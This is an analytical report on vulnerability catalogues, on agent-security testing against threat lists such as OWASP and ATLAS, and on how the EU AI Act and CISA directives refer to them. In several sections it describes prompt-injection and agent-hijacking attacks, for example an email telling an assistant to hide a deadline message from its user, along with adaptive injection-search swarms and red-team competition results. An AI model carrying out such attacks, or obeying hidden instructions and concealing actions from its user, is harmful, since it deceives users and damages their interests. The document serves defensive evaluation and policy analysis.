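In its September 2025 vision paper, CISA argues that it should stay in charge of CVE because software companies have a conflict of interest (CISA, 2025). A company that discloses a flaw helps its customers but may lose sales or reputation. If CVE depended on such companies for money, they could press it to disclose less, a danger CISA calls "contribution-driven influence". CISA sells no software, and it compares its role to the government's role in the safety of cars, aircraft and medicines.

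CISA also needs the data. Andersen notes in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities couldn't exist without CVE. An agency that uses a catalogue every day to set deadlines has a good reason to keep it accurate, and this is probably a better argument than neutrality.

The weakness is the condition of CISA itself. By March 2026 it had been through budget cuts, staff reductions and more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik, who ran CISA's vulnerability response and sat on the CVE board, was preparing to leave that autumn. Outsiders also can't read the contract, which makes it hard to hold CISA accountable for it.

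Supporters of a government role want a firmer legal basis for it, and a proposed amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law. According to runZero, a security company, CISA currently cannot appoint board members, and the amendment would give it authority over who joins. CISA and NIST would also have to write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and NVD. The amendment was still a proposal in August, and officials were warning against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern was reasonable, because CWE was slow to take in hardware even though MITRE could widen the scope itself, and a scope fixed by statute would probably have been no quicker to change.

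In September 2026 CISA published a second paper, on governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, who saw the paper as the basis for a framework more than a framework. She said that many of the measures it suggests could be taken today, but that the programme doesn't share them publicly.

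### Independence from one government

Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit, during the April crisis. It was meant to make CVE less dependent on a single government sponsor, according to eSecurity Planet.

The case for a charity with many sponsors is that it could lose any one of them and carry on, whereas one country can now shut down CVE, which the whole world uses. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, raises the same concern about global dependence on a single registry. Several countries have passed laws that rely on CVE, but their governments have no vote on its budget. Board members also argued that the United States contributes less than people assume. In about six months of 2025, US taxes paid to create 2,264 records, or 9.6% of the total, while companies and agencies around the world supplied the rest.

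That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a CNA in Japan can write its own record but still needs somewhere to publish it and someone to issue the number, and the US government pays for both. Those shared services nearly stopped in April 2025. A foundation would have to raise the money for them, and the companies best able to give it include the suppliers whose flaws CVE lists. The foundation could limit how much each sponsor gives, but then it would need many more sponsors.

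The foundation has softened its position since the funding became more secure. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" asked Allor, one of its founders.

### A global catalogue with national services

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a Global Vulnerability Catalog in *CVE at a Crossroads*. The catalog would only give flaws unique identifiers and keep the records. Governments, philanthropies and industry would share the cost, and governments outside the United States would help to run it. Each country or region would then build its own services on top of the catalog.

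Under this plan, the global catalogue would hold the number CVE-2026-2579 and the affected versions of WowStore. The United States could add its own severity score and repair deadline, and the EU could add different ones. This seems the best of the three designs for limiting the effects of a failure. NIST was serving American priorities when it cut back its work on NVD in April 2026, but users everywhere lost information they had relied on. With separate services, each government could set priorities for its own users without claiming to serve everyone.

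It is also the hardest to bring about. Several governments would have to agree on shares of a budget that isn't public, and the institute notes that even the status of CVE's intellectual property is unclear. Someone would also have to decide what happens to CWE, which currently depends on the same contract as CVE. The institute wants a catalogue that helps developers eliminate recurring types of mistake, and that requires a maintained list of those types.

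Some parts of the three plans are compatible. CISA has promised a more international board and says it is looking at other sources of funding. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, supports CISA's vision and also wants other governments to help fund and govern CVE. A programme with CISA as its main sponsor, a published list of tasks and some foreign funding would meet many of the objections without a new institution.

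### European alternatives and fragmentation

Other organisations haven't waited for reform. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Union Vulnerability Database, which is built around CVE identifiers, so it protects Europe against losing an American website but not the numbering system itself. GCVE, which Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL launched at the time of the crisis, goes further by letting participating organisations issue identifiers without getting them from a central office. VulnCheck took the simplest precaution and reserved blocks of CVE numbers to assign if the system faltered.

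With separate numbering systems, one flaw could end up with several names, which CVE was created to prevent. Even within CVE, the PrestaShop flaw appears to have had two names. If a researcher's report on an email agent got a number in each system, a scanner might raise two alarms for one problem, and a study of prompt injection might count it twice.

Noble thinks people can solve this by translating between sources, and "probably faster than we think". She is probably right about ordinary software, since two records that list the same versions and patch are easy to match. Agent flaws will be harder to match. One organisation might record the refund problem against the email agent and another against the model inside it, and somebody would have to read both closely to see that they describe the same attack.

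So far the systems are mostly complementary. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA said in August 2026 that the agency didn't see its database as duplicating CVE. That could change, as CSO Online reported early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Companies selling in Europe would then have a legal reason to treat the ENISA identifier as the main one.

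### Companies that sell protection

CISA worries that software makers want fewer entries. For the AI frameworks, the incentive is often the opposite. A company that sells protection for agents benefits when a respected catalogue lists more threats to agents, especially threats its product can detect. Zenity, which sells such protection, helped write many of ATLAS's agent techniques.

A company could skew a catalogue like this just by proposing the real attacks it knows best. The catalogue would then have many fine distinctions in one area and few entries elsewhere. ATLAS does have detailed entries on attacks through agents' tools and none that fits the false police tip. But the tip is excluded because ATLAS focuses on adversaries, and it had that focus before Zenity contributed. The agent entries also describe attacks that researchers have carried out, so Zenity probably influenced which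 threats MITRE described first rather than persuading it to list threats that don't exist.

OWASP's ranking gives more reason for suspicion, though the evidence is ambiguous. In the 2026 vote, practitioners ranked prompt injection higher, and misinformation lower, than the incident data alone would suggest. Security companies sell defences against prompt injection, while the market for security products that stop a chatbot from being wrong is much smaller. Commercial interests could therefore explain the vote, but the same pattern could appear if victims rarely notice injections, or if security people simply vote for security problems. Publishing separate results for voters who work for vendors and those who don't would help distinguish these explanations.

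ATLAS's evidence labels and OWASP's outside reviewers and incident data limit how much a company can promote the threats it favors. MITRE, which doesn't sell security products, also makes the final decision on ATLAS entries.

When MITRE started CWE, it signed non-disclosure agreements with about a dozen tool makers and researchers, which allowed it to remove their names and merge their material into one list (MITRE's *Process for Building the Common Quality Enumeration Framework*). A company that gets no public credit has less to gain from a flattering entry, but readers can't see who supplied what. Naming the contributor of each entry seems safer for AI frameworks, where a few young companies supply much of the expertise.

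OpenAI and Anthropic are both in the pilot that lets AI companies assign CVE identifiers, and they have an interest in publishing records because each one is also evidence of what their models can do. The pilot gives the responsible supplier or CNA the first chance to act, which is some protection against companies collecting records for publicity. In August, the CVE board agreed to set up a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit in AI-assisted discovery.

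### Speed and survival

The funding crisis did little to slow revision. The CVE Program amended its CNA rules in May 2025, a month after the contract nearly expired, and MITRE added a new AI weakness to CWE that September, during the 11-month extension. Secure funding didn't speed up revision much either. The board learned in January 2026 that funding was secure, but the rules that took effect in August still had no test specific to AI.

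An interruption in funding can slow a catalogue greatly, as NVD's lapsed contract showed. Continuous funding prevents this, which is reason enough to want a protected budget line or several sponsors, but neither gives anyone a reason to revise an entry sooner.

The catalogues sped up most clearly when organisations changed who could do the work. CVE's output jumped once CNAs wrote their own records, although the same government was still paying. CWE's prompt injection entry progressed quickly once a working group took it up, and ATLAS grew fastest after companies began contributing techniques. Other things also changed in each case, including the amount of material to record, but people with the right knowledge had the time and permission to write entries.

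Release schedules are a minor cause of delay. A technique that just misses an ATT&CK release waits about six months for the next one, while prompt injection took four years to be added. Most of that lag came from ATT&CK's requirement for evidence of real attacks, or from the editors' priorities.

The effect of board membership is harder to judge. A more international CVE board would help the catalogue survive by giving other countries a reason to keep using it, but it might also slow decisions because more people would have to agree. Adding specialists in AI agents would be more likely to speed up work on the guidance that CNAs lack, provided they did some of the drafting, since the slow progress of CVE's AI working group suggests that discussion alone isn't enough.

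Public targets might also help, but there is little evidence for this. CISA tracks how many active CNAs include both a severity score and a CWE label in their records, and the share rose by 9.4 percentage points in a year, to 79.9% in August 2025. CISA doesn't establish that the tracking caused the rise, and a CNA can fill in the CWE field with a vague label. No comparable public figure shows how long MITRE takes to answer a proposal for a new weakness or technique, so its sponsors can't easily reward faster answers.

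## How tests of AI agents follow the threat lists

Companies and government institutes often decide what to test an agent for by working through a threat list, but a list entry leaves most of the test open. A test for OWASP's "Agent Goal Hijack" could use a hidden line in an email or a false note in the agent's memory, and give the attacker one attempt or several hundred. Two testers who start from the same entry can therefore get very different results for the same agent.

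### From a category to a test

The tester first turns the category into a scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

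The tester then decides what the attacker can see and control. Here the attacker writes only that one email, but can read the whole conversation up to that point and knows exactly which action the agent should take. Few real attackers would know that much, but a real attacker could send a second email after seeing what the first one did, which this test doesn't allow.

An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on the pass criterion as on the attack itself. Dziemian and colleagues usually count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action and also conceals this in its reply to the user. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the action, but the published success rate is 8.5%. The lower figure would mislead a web shop's owner, who loses money on a wrong refund whether or not the agent mentions it. The rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE*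 (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, 19.6% of attacks were counted as compromising the agent when a language model was the judge, compared with 15.4% under a simpler automatic check.

Because agents behave differently from run to run, the tester also has to choose a number of trials. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers five malicious tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would almost never all fail:

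`0.43^25 ≈ 0.0000000007`

The average stopped at 80% because the tasks were not equally easy, and nearly every attempt at some of them probably failed. The tasks also differed in how much harm they could do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files, so CAISI recommends looking at each task's result as well as the average.

There is no settled standard for these choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) ran a joint exercise on testing agents, partly to develop common practices. Its members include the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission.

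### Testing products against ATT&CK

Security companies have been testing against a catalogue for longer. In ATT&CK Evaluations, vendors volunteer their products and MITRE imitates real attackers, based on public reports of their behaviour. In earlier rounds, MITRE imitated the groups APT3, APT29 and FIN7. It publishes what each product detected or blocked, without ranking the vendors.

The main weakness is that vendors can tune their products to the test by reading the same public reports and preparing for the steps they describe. The vendor Cynet advertises that it detected 100% of the techniques in the 2025 round without changing its product's configuration, and adds that results in production may vary. Such a score is good evidence that the product detects those particular procedures, but weaker evidence that it would detect the same techniques when an attacker carries them out in another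 way.

According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, many practitioners also struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better. Vendors can then choose the figures that suit them.

Tests can lag behind the catalogue they are based on. SecurityWeek reports that the 2025 round of MITRE's tests was the first to include attacks on cloud infrastructure and to check whether products detect reconnaissance. ATT&CK had listed cloud techniques since 2019 and reconnaissance since 2020. Some of this delay is understandable, because MITRE has to build a realistic environment to test each new kind of attack, but only has to write a description to add one to the catalogue.

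### How much of the OWASP lists the tests cover

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ACE, one of the broader attack sets for agents. ACE was built from 4,047 recorded sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It tests detectors that look for signs of an attack in session records, rather than the agent itself. King and colleagues compared ACE with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 language-model list and 15 from the February 2025 guide to agentic threats. ACE represents 11 of them and partly covers three more.

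*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for agents, also states how many OWASP categories its own list of risks covers:

| OWASP list | ACE | SingGuard-NSFA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model list, 2025 edition | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Guide to agentic threats | 5 of 15, and 3 partly | 8 of 17 |
| Agentic Top 10 | Not compared | 6 of 10 |

Neither comparison uses the language-model list that OWASP released in August 2026. The totals for the agentic guide differ because King and colleagues used the first version, and OWASP has since added two threats. Coverage figures, like OWASP numbers, therefore need to be cited with the edition they refer to.

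ACE and SingGuard-NSFA both leave out most threats that involve several agents. ACE runs one agent at a time, so it can't include forged messages between agents. It also omits threats that target the person supervising the agent. SingGuard-NSFA covers manipulation of people but leaves out insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, rogue agents and the supply chain. These gaps probably exist because the missing threats take more work to test. A tester needs only a file to plant a hidden instruction but a whole system of agents to study how a fault spreads.

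A category can also count as covered when it contains very few attacks. King and colleagues list only one attack under the supply chain, which tampers with the structure of a tool's inputs and outputs, though other attacks in ACE also arrive through compromised tools. Overlap between categories makes coverage easier to achieve too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes 451 public reports of agent failures and vulnerabilities that fall within the scope of OWASP's agentic Top 10, and each fits 2.14 of the list's categories on average. One well-chosen test case could therefore count towards two or three categories.

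Kumar and colleagues used their registry to examine InjecAgent, an older benchmark whose 1,054 cases are all indirect prompt injections, generated by combining 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks. The cases cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of target and leave out others, such as memory stores and systems of several agents. InjecAgent also tests for none of the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. To cover such failures, a tester would have to vary the agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without planting anything hostile. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security for agents, but this gap is easy to confirm from InjecAgent's design.

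King and colleagues used the categories to imitate the arrival of a new kind of threat, which is more useful than counting them. They trained detectors on some families of attack and tested them on a family they had left out. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector scored 0.988 on familiar families and 0.850 on unfamiliar ones. The second score is a better guide to how the detector would do against a threat that isn't on any list yet.

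### Known attacks and new ones

New attacks can also appear within a category that the tests already cover. In its January 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from its UK counterpart, AISI, then developed new attacks against a sample of office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

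The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, which the testers hadn't used to develop them. A checklist of threats wouldn't have shown the rise in the attack success rate from 11% to 81%, because the old and new attacks were both agent hijacking.

Public competitions find new attacks on a larger scale. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran one with AISI in 2025. According to Gray Swan, the prizes came to $171,800, and the sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which analyses the results, reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The competition's organisers then built a benchmark from attacks that had already worked, so its success rate was much higher, at nearly 100% against every agent they tested.

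In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, participants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A company could quote either 0.5% or 35% for the same model, and the second figure matters more if attackers can keep trying.

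Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Gray Swan and its partners keep most of the successful attacks private, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test. AISI and CAISI receive the full data, and each participating AI company gets the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The public gets the software for running the test and 95 attacks on Qwen, and outsiders can ask for an evaluation on the rest. This reduces the tuning problem in ATT&CK Evaluations, but readers have to trust the organisers to report the results fairly, and several of the organisers work for the companies whose models they test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security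 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports such competitions because security tests have to keep changing as attackers do.

It may become harder to find enough people to attack the models in these tests. The latest competition, in autumn 2026, had $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week. But Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

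AI can do some of this work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents to search for injections, making up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, one fixed attack succeeded against these models in at most 0.2% of runs.

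The two results aren't directly comparable. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and counted the model as failing if even one of 320 attempts succeeded. The scenarios and surrounding software also differed. Even so, the gap is so large that a near-perfect result against a fixed attack can't show that a model is safe from an attacker who adapts. Reflection notes this limit in its report.

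The result also depends on the attacking model. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood all 150 attempts in 79% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker, but in 31% when the attacker was the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. An agent's test results can therefore become outdated when someone releases a better model, even if the agent and the threat list stay the same.

The attacking agents worked from their own catalogue of techniques. When an attack succeeded in a way that matched no strategy in the catalogue, a language model could add a new entry. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty catalogue. Flash resisted in 5% of scenarios when Argon updated the catalogue after each success, and in 35% when the catalogue stayed empty. An attacker that records what works can therefore revise its catalogue many times between two editions of OWASP's list.

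A large collection of attacks may contain only a few kinds. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers trained copies of a small model to resist attacks found by two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger set did worse against unfamiliar attacks, which hijacked it in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. The sample is small, but three of the four comparisons went the same way. Testers could see how varied their attacks are by sorting the successful ones by technique, as the researchers' own tool does.

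### Coverage and risk

An invented example shows why a test can cover every category and still be a poor guide to risk. Suppose a web shop's agent faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year in five categories. Prompt injection accounts for 900 of them and the other four categories for 25 each. The owner is choosing between two agents, both tested in all five categories:

| | Attempts a year | Success against agent A | Success against agent B |
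|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 900 | 11% | 2% |
| Each of the other four | 25 | 0% | 20% |
| Average of the five categories | | 2.2% | 16.4% |
| Successful attacks a year | | 99 | 38 |

Agent A has a much better average, but it would suffer more than twice as many successful attacks. If attackers then improved their injections as much as CAISI's testers did, raising the success rate from 11% to 81%, agent A would suffer 729 successful attacks, with no change in its coverage or its score on the old test.

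Weighting the categories by frequency would help only for a while. If attackers notice that agent B is weak in the other four categories and move all their attempts there, 200 attacks would succeed instead of 38. The owner may not know the frequencies anyway. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their own counts for this, because the counts depend on who publishes reports. A rare attack can also cost more than hundreds of small refunds.

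*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the damage an owner wants to prevent, and uses the threat lists to look for ways it could happen. In its example, a small company uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer wants other customers' data. The attacker has to redirect the agent and get the data out. The assessor rates the likelihood of each step by its easiest route, takes the harder step's rating as the likelihood of the whole attack, and multiplies it by the impact. The result is 9, the highest possible score.

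Cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs leaves the risk at 9, because the agent can still send the data by email or chat. Limiting whom it can email and removing suspicious links from its messages reduces the risk to 3, but the injection is still just as likely to work. A test that measured only whether the agent obeys a hidden instruction would therefore show no improvement, although the customers' data would be much safer.

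These ratings are expert judgements on a three-point scale, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean losses would fall by two thirds. The method also works when there is no attacker. In another case, the developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a faulty database command that corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers that risk from 6 to 3.

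## How laws and official guidance refer to threat lists

A company can start testing its agents against a new threat list the day it comes out, but legal duties usually change more slowly. The speed depends on how the law refers to threats. A law can name the threats itself, refer to a technical standard (usually one dated edition), or require people to follow the current version of a list kept by an agency. The EU's AI Act names some threats and relies on standards for the detail, while US federal agencies have had to follow a changing list since 2021.

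### Threats named in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, so the CV-scoring model in David C's example would probably count. The web shop's email agent probably isn't high-risk, and if it isn't, Article 15 doesn't apply to it, whatever permissions it has.

The text, which the EU publishes in the European Commission's *Article 15*, starts with a general duty. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists problems that a system's maker must address "where appropriate":

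- **Data poisoning:** someone manipulates the training data.
- **Model poisoning:** someone manipulates pre-trained components used in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion:** someone designs an input to make the model commit a mistake.
- **Confidentiality attacks.**
- **Model flaws.**

The Commission's 2021 proposal already named three of the five threats on this list: data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Legislators added the other two before adopting the Act in June 2024. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, although the term was 21 months old by then and OWASP had ranked it first among the risks to language-model applications. MCP came out later, in November 2024.

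Agent threats fit the list unevenly:

| Threat to an agent | Closest words in the list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in a CV changes the candidate's score | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Fairly good |
| An agent reveals private data to an attacker | Confidentiality attacks | Good |
| An attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory | Data poisoning | Poor, because the memory isn't training data |
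| An attacker tampers with a tool the agent uses | Model poisoning | Poor, because the tool has no part in training |
| An agent uses its owner's permissions for a stranger | None | Only the general duty applies |

A company could even dispute the first row by arguing that a model which follows an instruction hasn't made a mistake. But the general duty would still apply, because the candidate has altered the system's output without permission. A regulator could apply the same duty to the poisoned memory and the tampered tool. The general wording covers new threats better than the list does, but it gives a company much less guidance on handling them.

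A different paragraph of Article 15 covers failures without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unintentionally for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. The paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, particularly those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. It would probably apply if a high-risk agent did something like sending the false police tip, which CVE, ATT&CK and ATLAS cannot cover.

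### Standards and their editions

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Each citation applies to a particular edition, so a revised edition doesn't have this effect until the Commission cites it too.

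US regulations have a similar rule. An agency can make an outside document binding by "incorporating it by reference", but under the Office of the Federal Register's rules (1 CFR part 51), this covers only the approved edition, not later revisions. If an agency had required its suppliers to test against OWASP's 2025 language-model list, OWASP's August 2026 edition would not have changed that duty. LLM03 would still clearly mean supply chain risks, but the suppliers could keep ranking excessive agency sixth until the agency amended its rule.

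The AI Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated May 2026 and was written by a joint committee of two European standards bodies. It closely follows the Act's list of five problems. Its chapter on measures has a section on each problem, divided according to the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. These sections fill about eleven pages, and a final section on threats to generative AI, including language models, takes up about one.

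The committee clearly knew about newer threats, since the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. It describes indirect injection as instructions that reach a system through sources such as documents, web content or retrieved information. The old list still seems to have shaped the new standard, probably because the committee's task was to support that paragraph of the Act.

Some of the draft's definitions help close the gap. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system uses while running or retrieves from elsewhere, which could cover a false note in an agent's memory. A standard can't change the Act, but a company that wants the presumption of conformity would have to address this wider meaning. The draft's definition of an adversarial example helps less, because it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which describes a stop sign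 with a few altered pixels better than a paragraph of hidden instructions. "Model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly, would fit the CV better.

The draft gives companies methods for identifying the threats and vulnerabilities that matter for their own systems. It doesn't require them to follow any outside document, so they aren't tied to a particular edition of ATLAS, CWE or the OWASP lists. It also has sections on when to test during a system's life and on what testers should assume an attacker knows. These methods could keep the standard useful after its own list of threats goes out of date, because a company would have to consider how an attacker might reach its agent's tools even if the standard never mentioned MCP.

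But the draft gives the company a lot of discretion over methods. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the company can use another measure, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, which other requirements still cover. This distinction is difficult to make for agents, because a wrong refund can involve both an injection and an ordinary authorisation mistake.

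The draft is also late. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that it was due to go out for comment by 27 August 2025 and went out on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. DIN charged at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft, which must have discouraged some small companies and researchers from commenting.

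CEN still listed the draft as not harmonised after the comment period began. A companion standard on quality management had got further by then, with voting closed on 11 June (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), but it hadn't been harmonised either.

### A list that changes while the rule stays the same

CISA set up its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021, under a directive that told federal agencies to fix the flaws listed there. A CISA notice from July 2025, which Cal Poly's *Feed aggregator* reproduces, calls the catalogue a "living list". When CISA finds evidence that attackers are exploiting another flaw, it adds the flaw's CVE identifier, and agencies must then fix that flaw too, without any change to the directive.

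The authority for these directives comes from Congress. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the current one, cites a law that authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue them and another that requires agencies to comply. The directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

CISA can add a flaw to its list within days of the flaw's publication, as it did with one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Langflow users assemble an agent as a "flow" of connected components, which can contain Python code. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), one web address on a Langflow server let anyone build a public flow without logging in. That was intentional, but the server also accepted a flow sent by the visitor in place of the saved one, and ran any code in it. GitHub published the CVE record on 20 March 2026. CISA added the flaw to its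 list on 25 March and gave agencies until 8 April to deal with it.

CISA had listed another Langflow flaw in May 2025, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. It listed a third on 7 July 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026), which encouraged users to apply the available updates. In August it listed a fourth, which let an attacker without an account take full control of a default installation. Agencies had to fix that flaw by 7 August, Paganini (2026) reported on 5 August in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*.

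The list also includes other AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that September's additions included LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to language models. The list also covers flaws that attackers use agents to exploit. Paganini describes a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent, based on a DeepSeek model, looked for another flaw by itself when its first attack failed. One of the flaws was in Apache Tomcat, which is ordinary web server software.

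CISA can move this quickly partly because it has little to decide. Each flaw already has an identifier and a description, so CISA mainly needs evidence of exploitation and an action for agencies to take. It doesn't have to define a new kind of threat. The Langflow flaws from March and August, for example, let outsiders run their own code, a problem that CWE has described for years.

The list also has the same gaps as CVE, because it can't include an agent failure that has no CVE identifier. That leaves out the false police tip and any injection against a hosted agent whose maker doesn't assign an identifier. A federal agency could therefore fix everything on the list and still run an email agent that follows instructions from strangers.

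ExecutiveGov reported that the June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, replaced the one from 2021. Agencies must now fix the highest-risk flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. They have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

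### Certainty, control and speed

Companies need to know what the law will require before they design a product. A list in a statute helps because it rarely changes. When it does change, elected politicians have debated and voted on it, and a company that disagrees can lobby them in public. The disadvantage is that the list becomes outdated. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. That is fast for EU legislation, and legislators were in a hurry because the high-risk duties were due to start that August. Even so, ATLAS could have added new techniques eight times in those eight months.

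A standard is easier to change than a statute, but fewer people have a say in it. Committee members write it, and most of the public never sees a draft. The Commission also has to cite each new edition, and the delay to prEN 18282 suggests that standards can be slow to produce. A pinned edition gives a company a fixed text to build and test against, and a regulator can't accuse the company of missing a threat that was added to the list after that edition.

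Requiring companies to follow a regularly updated list of AI threats would be much more controversial than CISA's catalogue. If EU law required makers of high-risk systems to protect against every technique in the current version of ATLAS, MITRE, a US non-profit, could create new legal duties in Europe every month, and companies that sell protection for agents would have helped to write some of them. It would also be unclear what compliance meant, because prompt injection has no complete fix, unlike the Langflow flaw, which an agency can resolve by installing an update.

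CISA's list avoids most of these difficulties. It binds the government's own agencies, so a private company can't be fined for missing a deadline. The original directive didn't penalise agencies for being late either, according to SecurityWeek. A new entry sets a deadline instead of making past conduct unlawful, so agencies always have time to act, even if only three days. Such deadlines would be worth copying in rules for companies, because they let a list change without immediately putting anyone in breach.

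The new requirements apply directly only to federal agencies, but they may also reach suppliers. Wiley expects contracting officers to start writing them into suppliers' contracts. A supplier could then be contractually required to follow a list it has no vote on. This seems acceptable for a list of flaws with known exploits, because few people would argue for leaving those flaws in place. It would be harder to defend for a list of things that agents might do wrong, because reasonable people disagree about what belongs on it.

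### Official work on agents in 2026

Governments worked on recommendations for agents for much of 2026, most of them non-binding. In January, CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents during development and deployment. Replies were due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026).

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, about three weeks before that deadline, so it must have settled the general plan before seeing all the replies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aim is for agents to act securely on their users' behalf and work together across different systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts to the work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source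 protocols for agents, and researching agents' security and identity.

The research on agent identity could matter most for keeping threat lists useful. When an email agent issues a refund, the shop's records may show only that someone used the owner's credentials. If the agent had its own identity, an investigator could tell its actions apart from the owner's, and an analyst would have better evidence for deciding which technique or weakness to record.

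NIST is also adapting its existing security rules for AI. Federal agencies already choose their protections from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which select and adjust those controls for particular uses, including single agents and systems of several agents. An overlay describes what the defender should do, such as limiting an agent's permissions, so it doesn't need a new entry for each way of exploiting those permissions. Defenders still need some list of threats to judge whether the controls are sufficient.

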